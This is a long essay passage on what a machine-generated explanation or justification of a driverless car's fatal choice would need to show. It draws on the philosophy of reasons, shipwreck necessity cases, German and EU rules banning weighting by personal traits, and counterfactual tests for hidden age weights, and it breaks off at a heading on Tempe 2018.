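# Explaining why an autonomous system chose one fatal outcome over another: what a machine-generated justification would need to show

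## Causes, reasons and justifications

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that perform a vehicle's entire driving task while the system is switched on. Cars with such systems carry passengers on public roads, and some have been in collisions that killed people. After such a death, relatives, police, manufacturers and regulators all ask why the car did what it did, but they don't all want the same answer. Some want to know what happened inside the machine, which a good log can often show. Others want to know whether the car's action was acceptable, and that takes argument as well as a log. Researchers have nonetheless proposed that the machine itself should supply the explanation or even the justification, so it matters what such a statement would have to contain before anyone should accept it.

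In an invented case, a driverless car is travelling at 60 km/h on a main road with two lanes in its direction. A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van fifteen metres ahead. A cyclist is riding in the lane to the left, close to the line. The software takes about 0.3 seconds to detect the pedestrian and apply the brakes, and in that time the car covers five metres. It then slows at 8 metres per second squared, about as hard as tyres on a dry road allow, but it would need about 22 metres in all to stop. It stays in its lane and hits the pedestrian at about 39 km/h, and the pedestrian dies. If it had steered left, it would have missed the pedestrian and struck the cyclist.

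One true answer to why the vehicle braked in its lane is the causal trace, the recorded sequence of inputs, internal states and outputs that produced the action. Laser sensors detected a shape beside the van, and software classified it as a pedestrian. The planner, which selects a path, calculated a penalty for braking straight ahead and a penalty for steering left, and the penalty for braking was lower. A controller then applied full brake pressure.

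Another true answer is that someone was in the left lane, and the car would have steered into that lane if it had been empty. This is an operative reason, meaning a consideration that would have changed the system's action if it had been different.

A person might also answer with a justification, which is an argument, good or bad, that the choice was permissible. They might say that braking was permissible given what anyone could have known at the time. Their reasons might be that the cyclist would have been in no danger unless the car steered at her, that braking reduced the speed of a collision that could no longer be prevented, and that other road users can predict a car that holds its lane.

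An investigator can have the trace and still not know why the car stayed in its lane. The cyclist's position may appear in the log among thousands of other values without having affected the decision. The car may have compared the injuries it expected on each path, followed a fixed rule against leaving its lane under hard braking, or run out of time before its planner computed any path to the left. In the last two cases, it would have done the same thing without the cyclist there. To distinguish these explanations, someone has to change a fact and see whether the action changes, for instance by rerunning the software with the left lane empty.

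We can also know the operative reason and have no justification. Suppose the tests show that the car did compare expected injuries, and that it braked because its engineers had given cyclists more weight than pedestrians after looking at past insurance payouts. We would then know what made the difference, but nobody would have argued that payouts are a decent basis for deciding whom to hit. Conversely, the argument about the cyclist, the collision speed and predictable driving may be sound even if the car stayed in its lane because its steering motor had failed.

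### Reasons that explain, motivate and favour

Philosophers of action drew similar distinctions long before driverless cars existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes reasons by the questions people use them to answer. A normative reason is a consideration that favours an action, whether or not anyone acts on it. A motivating reason is a consideration in the light of which somebody acts. An explanatory reason is a fact that explains the action, and it need not favour the action or have moved the agent. In the standard example, Othello kills Desdemona because Iago has persuaded him that she is unfaithful. Othello has no normative reason to kill her. His motivating reason is her infidelity, but she is in fact faithful, so the explanatory reason is that he believes she is unfaithful.

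A perception error can put the car in Othello's position. If the left lane is empty but the software mistakes a reflection in a shop window for a cyclist, the consideration on which the braking depends (a cyclist in the left lane) is false. The car brakes because the perception software registered a cyclist, although the facts favoured swerving. An investigator who writes that the car held its lane because of a cyclist describes how the software worked but wrongly implies that a cyclist was there.

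An operative reason is close to a motivating reason without the psychology. Calling the cyclist's presence operative means claiming that the action depended on it, while leaving open whether anything in the car took it as a reason. The idea that a genuine reason must have made a difference owes most to Donald Davidson's 1963 paper, "Actions, Reasons, and Causes". Until then, many philosophers were convinced that reasons could not be causes. They would have denied that "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude", an example from *Reasons, actions, and the will*, cites a cause of the kneeling. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, Davidson's case against them starts from the observation that people have many reasons for what they do and act on only one of them.

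The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who vacuums early in the morning, knowing that she will have no time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. She considers both to be reasons for starting early, but she may be acting on only one. Davidson held that the reason she acts on is the one that causes her action. He also took a reason to be a pair of mental states, roughly a desire and a belief. Most philosophers have since given up that part of his view, because people who deliberate think about the world and seldom about their own states of mind. Othello, for example, broods on Desdemona's supposed infidelity, not on his belief that she was unfaithful.

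Davidson's distinction between having a reason and acting on it applies equally to cars. The car's engineers can probably list five considerations that favour braking in lane, all true of that street on that day. A statement listing all five would be plausible, but the braking might not have depended on any of them. Language models write such lists very fluently, which is one reason to distrust them.

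Changing one fact at a time can fail to identify what caused an action when either of two causes would have been enough. Suppose the software had both a rule against leaving the lane and a heavy penalty for paths that touch a cyclist, and either would have kept the car in its lane. The car would still brake in its lane if the cyclist were removed, because of the rule, or if the rule were removed, because of the cyclist. Someone who tested only these separate changes would conclude that neither mattered. They would have to remove both together to see that the action depended on the pair.

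### Justification and excuse

People accused of causing a death can defend themselves in two ways that are easily confused. To justify an act is to argue that it was permissible, or even right. To excuse it is to concede that it was wrong and to give a ground for not blaming the person who did it. Imagine a human driver in the same street who swerves and kills the cyclist. Her lawyer might argue that the swerve was the best thing anyone could have done, which would justify it. Or the lawyer might say that she had half a second, was terrified, and turned the wheel without thinking. That second plea does nothing to show that the swerve was acceptable. (Legal systems disagree about which kind of defence necessity is.)

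Philosophers disagree about whether a person who acts in ignorance can be justified. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the case of a host who offers guests a cake, not knowing that it contains poison. Perspectivists hold that what a person has reason to do depends on what she knows or reasonably believes, so the host may be justified. Objectivists hold that it depends only on the facts. On their view, the poison was a conclusive reason against serving the cake, so the host was not justified, though they can still decline to blame her.

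Suppose the cyclist in the left lane was a dummy that a film crew was towing on a bicycle, and no sensor on the market could have distinguished it from a person. Given all the facts, the car ought to have swerved, but braking may have been acceptable given what anyone could have known. The perspectivist standard, which assesses a choice by what could have been known at the time, seems to me the only usable one for judging machines after a crash, since almost any fatal choice looks unjustified once all the facts are known.

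There is a dispute about whose knowledge counts in a justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several versions of the constraint, based on what the person knows, what she is in a position to know, or what she reasonably believes. These usually differ little for a human driver, but they can differ greatly for a car because the manufacturer chose its sensors. If a single cheap camera missed the pedestrian for a full second, and a commonly available radar would have detected her, then the camera's limits explain the late braking but do not justify it.

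Excuses fit machines badly. Fear, fatigue and shock count as excuses because it would be unfair to blame a person who acted under them, and nobody blames a brake controller. "The software misclassified the pedestrian" is part of the causal trace. If it excuses anyone, it excuses a person, perhaps an engineer who had tested the classifier properly and had no sign of the fault. Time pressure is the best excuse most human drivers have, but it is of little use to that engineer, since the people who wrote the car's rule about lanes may have had two years to do so, even though the car had only 0.3 seconds to act.

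### Why this rather than that

When the pedestrian's relatives ask why the car braked, they usually mean why it braked in its lane rather than swerving. Philosophers call such questions contrastive, and they call the option that did not happen the foil. Peter Lipton's 1990 paper "Contrastive Explanation" argues that to explain why P happened rather than Q, one must cite a causal difference, which is a cause of P with no counterpart in the history of Q's not happening. In an old medical example he discusses, syphilis explains quite well why Jones rather than Smith developed paresis, if Smith never had syphilis, although it does not explain very well why Jones developed paresis, since few people with syphilis do.

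The car's speed, the parked van, the fifteen metres and the grip of the tyres are all causes of the death, but they would have been present whichever way the car went. A report could therefore list every one of them accurately and still not answer the relatives' question.

The operative reason given earlier, "There was somebody in the left lane", is incomplete, because there was somebody in the car's own lane as well. The cyclist's presence did matter, since an empty left lane would have changed the outcome, but it does not by itself explain why the car chose one occupied lane over the other. The choice must also have depended on something else, which could be a penalty for crossing the line, the lower speed of impact if the car stayed in its lane (a tyre that is steering hard has less grip left for braking), or a difference in the weight that the engineers gave to the two people. The investigator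 needs to find the factor that, if changed, would have reversed the choice with both people still in the same places.

Other people may ask about the same death with different foils in mind. A police officer may ask why the car braked when it did rather than half a second sooner, and the answer is the van. A city official may ask why it was doing 60 rather than 40, and the answer is that someone set the speed limit at 60 and someone programmed the car to drive at the limit. Tim Miller's 2019 review, "Explanation in Artificial Intelligence", which brought work from philosophy and psychology to computer scientists, reported that people's requests for explanation are contrastive in this way and often leave the foil unsaid. An explainer therefore has to work out what the questioner is comparing the event with. People also want one or two causes selected from the many.

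Much of the engineering literature uses a looser definition of explanation. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) defines an explanation as information that someone presents intelligibly as "a reason or part of a reason" for an outcome. By that definition, any relevant line of the log would qualify, with or without a foil. The paper's leading example is the Molly problem, which comes from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology. An unoccupied self-driving car hits a girl called Molly as she crosses a road alone, and there are no witnesses. Omeiza and colleagues expect an explanation after the event to include what the vehicle observed and the road rules and signs on which it acted, as clues to the causes. That record would be valuable, but they also write that vehicles should "explain or justify" their decisions,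 as if either would be enough, when Molly's parents would need both an explanation and a justification.

### Whether a machine can act for reasons

So far "reason" has meant only something on which an action depended. Some philosophers deny that a machine can have reasons in any richer sense. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued this in 2015 against autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that select and attack targets with no human operator involved. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2015) reconstructs one of their arguments in three lines:

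1. For an autonomous weapon to exercise moral judgment, moral judgment must be codifiable, that is, reducible to an exhaustive list of principles.
2. Moral judgment is not codifiable.
3. Therefore an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgment.

The second premise has respectable support. John McDowell argued in 1979 that even the subtlest moral code would seem wrong in some cases if applied mechanically. Jonathan Dancy went further and held that moral judgment does not depend on general principles at all. The lane rule, "Never leave the lane under hard braking", is an example. It is usually sensible, but following it would be terribly wrong if there were five children ahead and a hedge to the left.

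The first premise is weaker. Philosophical Disquisitions objects that a programmer can have a machine infer its own principles from a large set of sample cases, so nobody needs to write the list. It also doubts that anyone should claim with confidence that something is impossible in principle for artificial intelligence. Both objections look stronger now than in 2015, because training on examples has become a normal way to build such software. Even if nobody could write the rules down, it would not follow that no machine could judge well, though neither objection proves that a trained system does.

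The other argument of Purves and his colleagues applies no matter how the machine is built. Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, quotes its central example, a sociopathic soldier. The soldier takes no pleasure in hurting people, but he does not see harm to someone as a reason against an act. He likes following orders and keeps to the rules of war, attacking only combatants and using only proportionate force. Purves and his colleagues expect their readers to be troubled by an army that sends such a man to decide who lives. They think an autonomous weapon is in the same position, however well it performs, because it conforms to moral reasons without acting for them.

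This rests on a common view of what acting for a reason involves. Davidson wrote that the agent must see something to be said for the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on a radio out of a brute disposition and sees no point in doing so. His behaviour is regular and predictable, but he does not seem to be acting for a reason, and the braking car seems rather similar.

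A functionalist will reply that this asks for too much, because a state counts as a belief or an aim by virtue of what causes it and what it leads to. Daniel Dennett's intentional stance applies a similar test from the observer's side, allowing us to ascribe beliefs and aims to a system when doing so lets us predict its behaviour reliably. An investigator could use this test. If the car slows for pedestrians and cyclists and ignores blown paper, steers round people when the next lane is free, and holds its lane when someone is in it, then "it stayed there because of the cyclist" is a well-supported claim about its reasons. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that a military robot is useful only if it can tell combatants from noncombatants, as soldiers must, and that its makers should also want it to respond properly to human blame. A machine that changed its conduct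 in response to blame would be less like the man with the radio. The requirement that an agent see its action as good is also disputed, because animals and young children seem to act for reasons without having the concept of good.

A functionalist account can give the investigator an operative reason, but not from ordinary driving alone, which will not distinguish a car that avoids hitting cyclists from one that avoids crossing lines. The ascribed reason is only as reliable as the range of situations it is based on, and fatal crashes tend to be unusual situations. The method does not show that the car valued the cyclist's life, but an investigator who wants to know what the braking depended on does not need to show that.

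The argument from the sociopathic soldier has a different defect, at least as an answer to the question about the crash. If the car cannot act for the right reasons, it could not have braked or swerved for the right reasons. The objection therefore counts equally against both options and gives no basis for judging which was worse. It does bear on whether anyone should have put the car on the road. Purves and his colleagues saw that their argument might apply to driverless cars, and Dombrovszki reports two replies they made. The first is that cars exist for peaceful purposes and lethal decisions are not part of their everyday operation. The second is that such decisions will be rare. Dombrovszki answers that the appeal to rarity needs a figure for how many lethal decisions are acceptable in a machine's life, which they never gave. Rarity also seems unlikely to comfort this pedestrian's relatives.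 In the end the three philosophers allowed that perhaps no autonomous system could meet their standard.

Philosophical Disquisitions describes a soldier of sound moral judgment who picks the wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine with no moral judgment that does so 5% of the time. Preferring the soldier means accepting four times as many wrong targets for the sake of his reasons. Purves and his colleagues mainly reply that just war theory requires combatants to act for the right reasons. Dombrovszki doubts that it requires this of ordinary soldiers. Road traffic has no such doctrine, and nobody investigates whether a driver stopped at a red light out of respect for life or fear of a fine. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* (Simpson, 2024) rejects the right-reasons argument as unsound. Two of the argument's three original proponents, Purves and Jenkins, have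 since acknowledged in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, written with Skerker, that critics of autonomous weapons have had difficulty explaining why being killed by a machine should differ morally from being killed by a human combatant.

### The reasons of designers and operators

Both sides of that dispute look for reasons inside the machine, but the reasons could also lie with the people who built and deployed it. Dombrovszki objects that the comparison with the sociopath ignores the developers' intentions. Armies want a machine without moral feeling because it will follow instructions precisely, and he thinks it may be enough if the commanders who give the orders have the right intention. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* also considers whether a weapon's behaviour directly expresses its commanders' reasons for deploying it, but rejects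 this as a ground for preferring human troops.

This view suits the car well. Whoever wrote the lane rule had motivating reasons in the full sense, and an investigator can look for them in meeting minutes, emails and test reports. Those reasons can be good or bad regardless of whether the rule is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a finance minister who taxes sugary drinks because her husband's company sells drinks low in sugar, although there is also a good public reason for the tax. A manufacturer might likewise adopt a rule that protects cyclists because its lawyers expect fewer lawsuits from collisions inside the lane. The rule could still be justified, but the people who adopted it would deserve less credit.

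The view also assigns responsibility to someone who can accept it. Omeiza and colleagues describe accountability as an exchange in which one party asks for an account and the other responds and, if necessary, accepts responsibility. They cast the vehicle as the party that responds, but although a vehicle can output information, it is people who accept responsibility, pay compensation and change the rule.

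Dombrovszki lists several difficulties with holding programmers responsible for a weapon. Learning software can produce outputs that its programmers did not expect. Programmers work in teams whose members rarely understand the whole system. Companies also reuse code, so a program for cars may end up in an infantry vehicle without its programmers' knowledge. Philosophers call the result a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed. The gap is a serious problem for blame but a smaller one for justification. Even if the car's habit of holding its lane emerged in training and no one chose it, someone chose to release the software after a certain amount of testing, and that choice was either defensible or not.

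Engineers decide how the system should act in kinds of situation, so nobody at the company chose between this pedestrian and this cyclist. They can defend the policy, perhaps with evidence that holding the lane saves lives over thousands of emergencies, but the relatives may accept that evidence and still think the rule gave the wrong result in this case. Whether the defence of the policy covers this case depends partly on whether the engineers could have foreseen the exception and reasonably provided for it.

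The designers' reasons are relevant to the death only if the car behaved as they intended. Suppose the design documents describe a careful comparison of the risks to everyone nearby and give good arguments for it, but in the last half-second the planner ran out of time and defaulted to braking straight ahead. Those arguments would then justify a choice the car never made. So the operative reason is worth finding, even for someone who thinks machines have no reasons of their own.

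No published investigation of a road crash appears to have found a driving system that, as in the invented case, weighed one person's death against another's and acted on the result. The literature on such choices relies on thought experiments. When Dombrovszki writes that autonomous vehicles sometimes have to make decisions about life and death, he is referring to philosophers' trolley-type dilemmas, not to a real collision, and Molly is fictional. After a test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, investigators found that engineers had decided well beforehand which people the software would expect to find crossing a road and how soon it could brake hard for them. Such decisions also distribute danger among road users on every trip, including those on which nobody is hurt.

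## What the law accepts when someone chose who would die

The defendants in the best-known court cases about choosing a victim acted in the middle of a disaster, whereas engineers who write an emergency rule for a car choose calmly, long before anyone is in danger. The defendants pleaded necessity, which means admitting that they acted on purpose but claiming that every other course would have been worse. Courts can accept that fairly easily from a hiker who breaks into a cabin to escape a blizzard, but they have been much more reluctant when the defendant killed somebody who threatened no one.

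### Two lifeboats

In 1841 the American ship *William Brown*, bound from Liverpool to Philadelphia, struck an iceberg 250 miles from land. The captain, the crew and about half of the passengers escaped in two boats, and the other thirty-one passengers went down with the ship. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Associate Justice Henry Baldwin, United States v. Holmes (1842)*, the larger boat leaked almost from the start and was too heavy to row to shore. About a day after the wreck, in heavy rain and a rough sea, its crew threw sixteen passengers but no sailors overboard. A passing ship picked up everyone else the next morning. Alexander Holmes was the only crewman the authorities could find in Philadelphia, so prosecutors charged him alone, with manslaughter.

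In *United States v. Holmes* (1842), Holmes's lawyers defended the decision to kill by arguing that the boat was sinking and that nobody has to wait for certain death to arrive before acting against it. They defended the choice of victims on the ground that the sailors had kept husbands and wives together and spared the women, which they called "a principle more humane than lots". They also argued that a court measuring the boat with "square, rule and compass" a year later could not judge what a man had done in it at midnight. The prosecution answered that no law let seamen decide when passengers must die, or how many.

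Justice Baldwin told the jury that necessity could make a killing lawful only if the danger was "instant, overwhelming", with no way to survive except by killing. The killer also had to be free of any duty to put the victim's safety first. Two sailors could fight over a plank that would hold only one of them, but a sailor could not take the plank from a passenger, whom he had a duty to protect. Only as many sailors as the boat needed to stay afloat could claim a place ahead of the passengers. People in equal positions should draw lots if they had time. Whether the killer faced a real necessity "cannot depend on his own opinion". The jury took about sixteen hours to convict Holmes and recommended mercy. Baldwin could have imprisoned him for three years but gave him six months and a $20 fine.

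In *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens* (1884), the England and Wales High Court considered a killing in a small boat. Thomas Dudley, Edwin Stephens, a third man and a seventeen-year-old boy, Richard Parker, had escaped in it when a storm wrecked their yacht. On 25 July, Dudley and Stephens killed Parker, and the three men fed on his body until they were rescued. The jury found that the men would probably have died otherwise, and that Parker, who was much weaker, would probably have died before them.

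Lord Coleridge, who delivered the judgment, held that killing Parker was murder. From the old textbooks, he concluded that the law recognised no necessity to kill except in defence against an attacker. Francis Bacon had thought otherwise, but Coleridge declined to follow him. He also asked how anyone could make the choice: "By what measure is the comparative value of lives to be measured?" The men had chosen the weakest and youngest, he noted, although they had no more need to kill him than one of themselves. He objected too that their defence would leave the decision to whoever stood to gain from it. Another judge, Grove, pointed out that if killing Parker was justified and no ship came, two of the survivors could next have killed the third, and then the stronger of the two could have killed the weaker. Three people might then lawfully die to give a fourth a chance. The court sentenced the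 men to death, and the Crown commuted the sentence to six months in prison.

The two courts disagreed about drawing lots. Baldwin could think of no fairer method, while Coleridge found it "somewhat strange" that the American case should rest on a ballot. In both cases, the defence could explain why anyone died better than why these people did. The defendants in both cases served short prison terms, but that mercy came after the judges had settled that the act was a crime, so it partly excused the men without justifying what they had done.

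### An authorisation in advance

No legislature had approved either killing beforehand, but the German parliament tried to give such approval for one kind of emergency. Section 14(3) of its Aviation Security Act allowed the armed forces to shoot down a plane that someone meant to use as a weapon against people's lives. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court declared the provision void in February 2006. The court's press release, *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006), gives two grounds. Parliament had relied on the federal government's power to use the armed forces for disaster relief, but the constitution did not allow them to use military weapons for that purpose. Shooting down the plane would also violate the right to life and the dignity of innocent passengers and crew.

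Supporters of the law argued that the passengers should die rather than the people below because the passengers were doomed anyway. In its *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006), the Bundesverfassungsgericht replied that a life has the same protection however little of it remains. It called the suggestion that passengers consent to the risk when they board "an entirely preposterous fiction". The state would be using the passengers' deaths as a means to save others, and would be doing so on poor information. A pilots' association had told the court that interceptor crews can see little of what is happening on board, and that any view of the hijackers' aims would usually remain speculative until the end.

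The court ruled that parliament could not make it lawful in advance to shoot down a plane with innocent people on board. It did not decide whether a minister who gave the order anyway would be guilty of a crime. It saw no violation of dignity if the plane carried only the attackers, who could save themselves by calling off the attack.

### From the emergency to the desk

Courts judge people less strictly when they had no time to think. Holmes's lawyers quoted a writer on natural law who did not blame a man under sudden attack for taking the most obvious way to save himself, even if a calmer man would have found a less harmful one. American negligence law has a similar rule, the sudden emergency doctrine. A driver who meets an unexpected danger she did not create only has to act as a reasonable person would in that emergency, so she may escape liability for a swerve that looks wrong afterwards.

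German criminal lawyers have discussed such cases for more than a century. In 1915 Josef Kohler imagined a motorist who can no longer stop, with people ahead, to the left and to the right. He asked whether a court could punish the motorist for steering so that one person died instead of another, and answered "certainly not". In 1951 Hans Welzel imagined a railway official who diverts a runaway wagon from a crowded passenger train onto a siding, where it kills three workers. Welzel did not think the official culpable either. Both men were asking whether to punish one person afterwards, not what rule a company should install in a hundred thousand cars.

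Little of this leniency carries over to an engineer, who wrote her rule months before the crash and can't plead time pressure. Baldwin told the jury that people who saw a disaster coming and had time to draw lots should have drawn them, even if the disaster itself came suddenly. His reasoning largely applies to the engineer. She can't know which street or which day, but she can foresee that a large fleet will eventually face an emergency with a person on either side, and that is enough warning to settle on a fair method.

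Unlike Holmes, who helped throw a passenger named Askin overboard, the engineer who wrote the car's rule chose no particular victim. If her rule lowers the danger to everyone, including the people it will eventually kill, that helps justify the rule, though it would not excuse a bad one. She can still use one part of the emergency plea, the claim that no careful team would have thought of this situation. The evidence for that claim would be in test plans and lists of hazards, and what the car did in the last half-second before the crash would hardly matter.

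### The German and European rules for vehicles

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, appointed by Germany's transport minister and chaired by former Constitutional Court judge Udo Di Fabio, published its rules in 2017. Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property. Under Rule 8, a real dilemma, such as a choice between one life and another, depends so much on the actual situation that nobody can standardise it or program an answer that is beyond ethical question. The commission accepted that a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but perhaps not culpably. It warned that courts reach such verdicts in retrospect, taking special circumstances into account, so programmers cannot readily turn them into general rules.

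Rule 9 prohibits any distinction based on personal features, including age, gender and "physical or mental constitution". It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another. Under the same rule, general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries "may be justifiable", and the people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who have no part in them.

Those statements are hard to reconcile, and the commission's members could not agree on an explanation. The commission argues in its report that programmers don't know who will be hurt, so software that lowers the risk to every road user equally serves even the people it later sacrifices. But it refuses to conclude that a car may kill one person to save several. Where everyone involved is already in imminent danger, as in Kohler's example, it allows that reducing the number of victims might be permissible, though the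 experts openly disagreed about this.

Suppose two pedestrians, not one, had stepped out in front of the car in the invented case. The commission's reasoning would probably still rule out steering at the cyclist, who would otherwise be in no danger. Choosing to hit fewer people would be easier to justify if the car were already sliding towards all three and could only affect how many it hit.

Parliament turned part of this into law in 2021. Section 1e(2) no. 2 of the Road Traffic Act requires a vehicle with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system, and sets three requirements for it:

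- (a) Its design must aim to avoid and reduce harm.
- (b) If it cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it must take account of their importance, with human life as the highest priority.
- (c) If the unavoidable alternatives are all harms to human life, it must not provide for "further weighting on the basis of personal characteristics" (in English translation).

The section does not include the commission's ban on offsetting victims or a duty to protect the larger number of people. In 2022 an implementing ordinance added that the car must not prioritize the protection of its occupants over that of other people. A Mercedes representative had earlier announced that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first. Coleridge's objection to letting the person who gains make the decision applies quite well to a carmaker that sells protection to the occupants.

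The European Union has a matching clause in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of automated driving systems for fully automated vehicles, such as shuttles on fixed routes. Under point 2.1.1.1 of its Annex II, in the event of "an unavoidable alternative risk to human life", the system "shall not provide for any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics of humans". The next point protects people outside the vehicle in much the same way as the German ordinance. The regulation does not list personal characteristics, so a reader has to decide whether frailty or body size is one.

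The ban on weighting stands as the European Commission adopted it in 2022. The regulation's consolidated text, dated 24 March 2026, includes the changes made by *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which mainly concern cars that park themselves. Those changes rewrite three definitions, amend Annex III and add an Annex V on parking, but none amends Annex II, which contains the ban.

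### The dilemmas that the German act leaves alone

Critics of the German act object that it leaves out the hardest question, whether a car may or must hit one person to spare several. They argue that the state has a duty to protect life under Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, and so cannot leave this decision to private companies. Companies still have to make it if the law leaves the question open. A car that never steers away will sometimes hit the larger group, and a car that chooses at random will kill more people over the years than one programmed to spare the larger group. The critics also cite surveys, including the online *Moral Machine* experiment with over two million participants, in which most people wanted the car to save the larger number.

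One reply, based on Rule 8, is that if real dilemmas depend on details nobody can list in advance, a statute that settled them would get many wrong. Another, based on the aircraft judgment, is that a German statute might also be unconstitutional, because a provision requiring cars to steer toward the smaller group looks a lot like advance permission to kill people who have nothing to do with the danger.

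The critics answer that roads are different. Shooting down a plane almost certainly kills its passengers, while a car's software compares estimates, often very rough, of the chances of collision and injury. The passengers and the people on the ground are also separate groups, but any road user might one day be in either the larger or the smaller group. If people had to choose a rule without knowing which group they would be in, most would choose to protect the larger one.

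The point about probabilities is good and covers most of the situations cars will meet. The point about shared risk is weaker. The court had dismissed the idea that passengers consent by boarding, and cyclists don't obviously consent by cycling. Road users also don't share the risk equally. Minibuses carry groups while cyclists mostly travel alone, so a rule that favoured saving more people would tend to shift danger from minibus passengers to cyclists. The commission's argument worked only if the programming reduced the risk to every road user "in equal measure".

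The act's wording also causes problems in ordinary engineering. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, compared the German, British, EU and UN rules and found the German ones openly inconsistent. One paragraph of the ordinance requires that operating the vehicle not endanger life and limb, which no moving car can guarantee, while another accepts the level of danger typical of local traffic. One passage requires vehicles to be about as safe as human drivers, and another requires them to be safer. Nolte and colleagues doubt that engineers can tell which trade-offs the law allows, and they recommend wording that would encourage designers to document their reasons for the trade-offs they make.

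Even if tests showed beyond doubt that a car steered at one person because there were two in its lane, German road traffic law would not settle whether that reason was acceptable. The law does settle whether a car may choose between people by their personal features, and the difficulty there is proving whether it did.

### Proving that age made no difference

To show that a car obeyed the ban on considering personal characteristics, somebody has to show that those characteristics played no part in its choice. Logs are poor evidence of that. A log with no field for age could come from a car that ignores age, or from one whose neural network responds to grey hair and a slow walk in the camera images. A statement in the log that the system did not consider personal characteristics would prove very little. Baldwin would not let a sailor's own opinion settle whether he had acted lawfully, and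 a statement generated by a carmaker's software should not settle whether the car did.

The obvious test is to rerun the emergency with only the forbidden feature changed. If the car hits a pedestrian of thirty, it must make the same choice with a pedestrian of seventy in the same place, moving at the same speed. Write the choice as D(x, a), where a is the person's age and x is everything else that the system receives. The requirement is then

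D(x, a) = D(x, a′)

for every situation x and every pair of ages a and a′. The same goes for sex.

One counterexample disproves this. No number of successful tests proves it, though they do limit how often it can fail. If testers draw 3,000 emergencies at random, change the age in each and never see a different choice, they can be about 95% confident that age would alter fewer than one in a thousand emergencies drawn in the same way. (The limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests.)

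Random emergencies are a poor test for a hidden weight, because a small weight changes the choice only when the options have nearly equal penalties. Suppose a planner gives braking in lane a penalty of 100 and steering left a penalty of 110, with an undisclosed 5% added for hitting a child. With a child ahead, the penalty for braking rises to 105, and the car still brakes. If the penalty for steering were 103, the same 5% would make the car steer left. Testers who watch only what the car does would detect the weight only in the second case, so they need either to see the penalties or to search deliberately for near ties.

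The EU clause prohibits weighting whether or not it changes the result, so a regulator who finds the extra 5% has found a breach. The child's parents also want to know whether the car would have acted differently without the extra 5%, and it might not have.

Changing only the age is difficult in practice. A planner that receives just a label such as "pedestrian" and a position is easy to test because it has no information about age. A system that works from camera images does have that information, and testers who replace a young woman in the video with an old one will probably also change her height, posture, clothes and walking speed. The car is allowed to respond to walking speed because it has to predict where she will be a second later.

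The hardest cases arise when a permitted input correlates with the forbidden one. Predicted injury is the best example, because an old person is more likely than a young one to die from the same impact. Suppose a car must hit one of two people at the same speed, and it chooses the path with the lower estimated chance of death. If the person ahead is thirty, with an estimated chance of 10%, and the person to the left is fifty, with 20%, the car goes straight on. If the person ahead is instead a man of eighty, with an estimated chance of 30%, the car steers left. Its software may have no variable for age, only an injury model that uses size, posture and gait.

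Whether this car passes the test depends on what the tester holds constant. If he changes the age but keeps the estimate at 10%, the choice stays the same, and the manufacturer can claim that age made no difference. If he lets the estimate rise with age, as it would on the road, the choice changes. Statisticians would call the first a test for the direct effect of age and the second a test for its total effect. Either test can fairly be described as "changing only the age", and the German and EU clauses do not specify which one counts.

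One argument for the stricter test is that the Ethics Commission named physical constitution among the forbidden features, which surely includes frailty. A ban would achieve little if a manufacturer could avoid it by replacing "old" with "fragile". Dudley and Stephens could have claimed that they ignored Parker's age and considered only that he was weak and likely to die first. Coleridge mentioned Parker's weakness and youth together and accepted neither as a reason for killing him.

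However, point 2.1.1 of the EU annex requires the system to minimise risks to occupants and other road users, and point 2.1.2 adds that their vulnerability "should be taken into account". A system probably cannot estimate risk well if it ignores how easily a person dies. The two requirements are compatible if vulnerability means the kind of road user, as it does when the annex gives pedestrians and cyclists as examples of vulnerable road users. A car could then treat a pedestrian as easier to injure than a driver protected by a steel body, but not as easier to injure than another pedestrian.

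That seems the better reading, and it would make compliance much easier to prove. The manufacturer would use one injury curve for all pedestrians, based on impact speed, so replacing one pedestrian with another could not change the estimate. But the estimates would be wrong for many individuals, and some old people might die who would have survived if the car had used a more exact model.

Body size raises a different problem, because a car may respond to it without weighing anybody's life. A child behind a parked van is harder to see than an adult, so the software may detect her a few tenths of a second later, when it no longer has time to compute a path to the left. If an adult were there instead, the car would steer left. The choice then changes with age even though the planner gave age no weight, so the clause on weighting may not cover it. To find out whether late detection caused the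 difference, testers would have to run both cases again, with the planner receiving the detection at the same moment in each, and compare the choices. If the choices match, the fault is in detection. The manufacturer may still have to answer for that under the general duty to avoid foreseeable collisions.

Sorting people by type of road user can still involve personal features. The annex's list of road users that the system must detect includes wheelchair users alongside cyclists and pedestrians. If the car uses a separate injury curve for wheelchair users, it treats people differently because of a physical condition, but if it uses the pedestrians' curve, it may ignore a vulnerability that it is supposed to consider under point 2.1.2.

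## Tempe, 2018, and what a full system log explained

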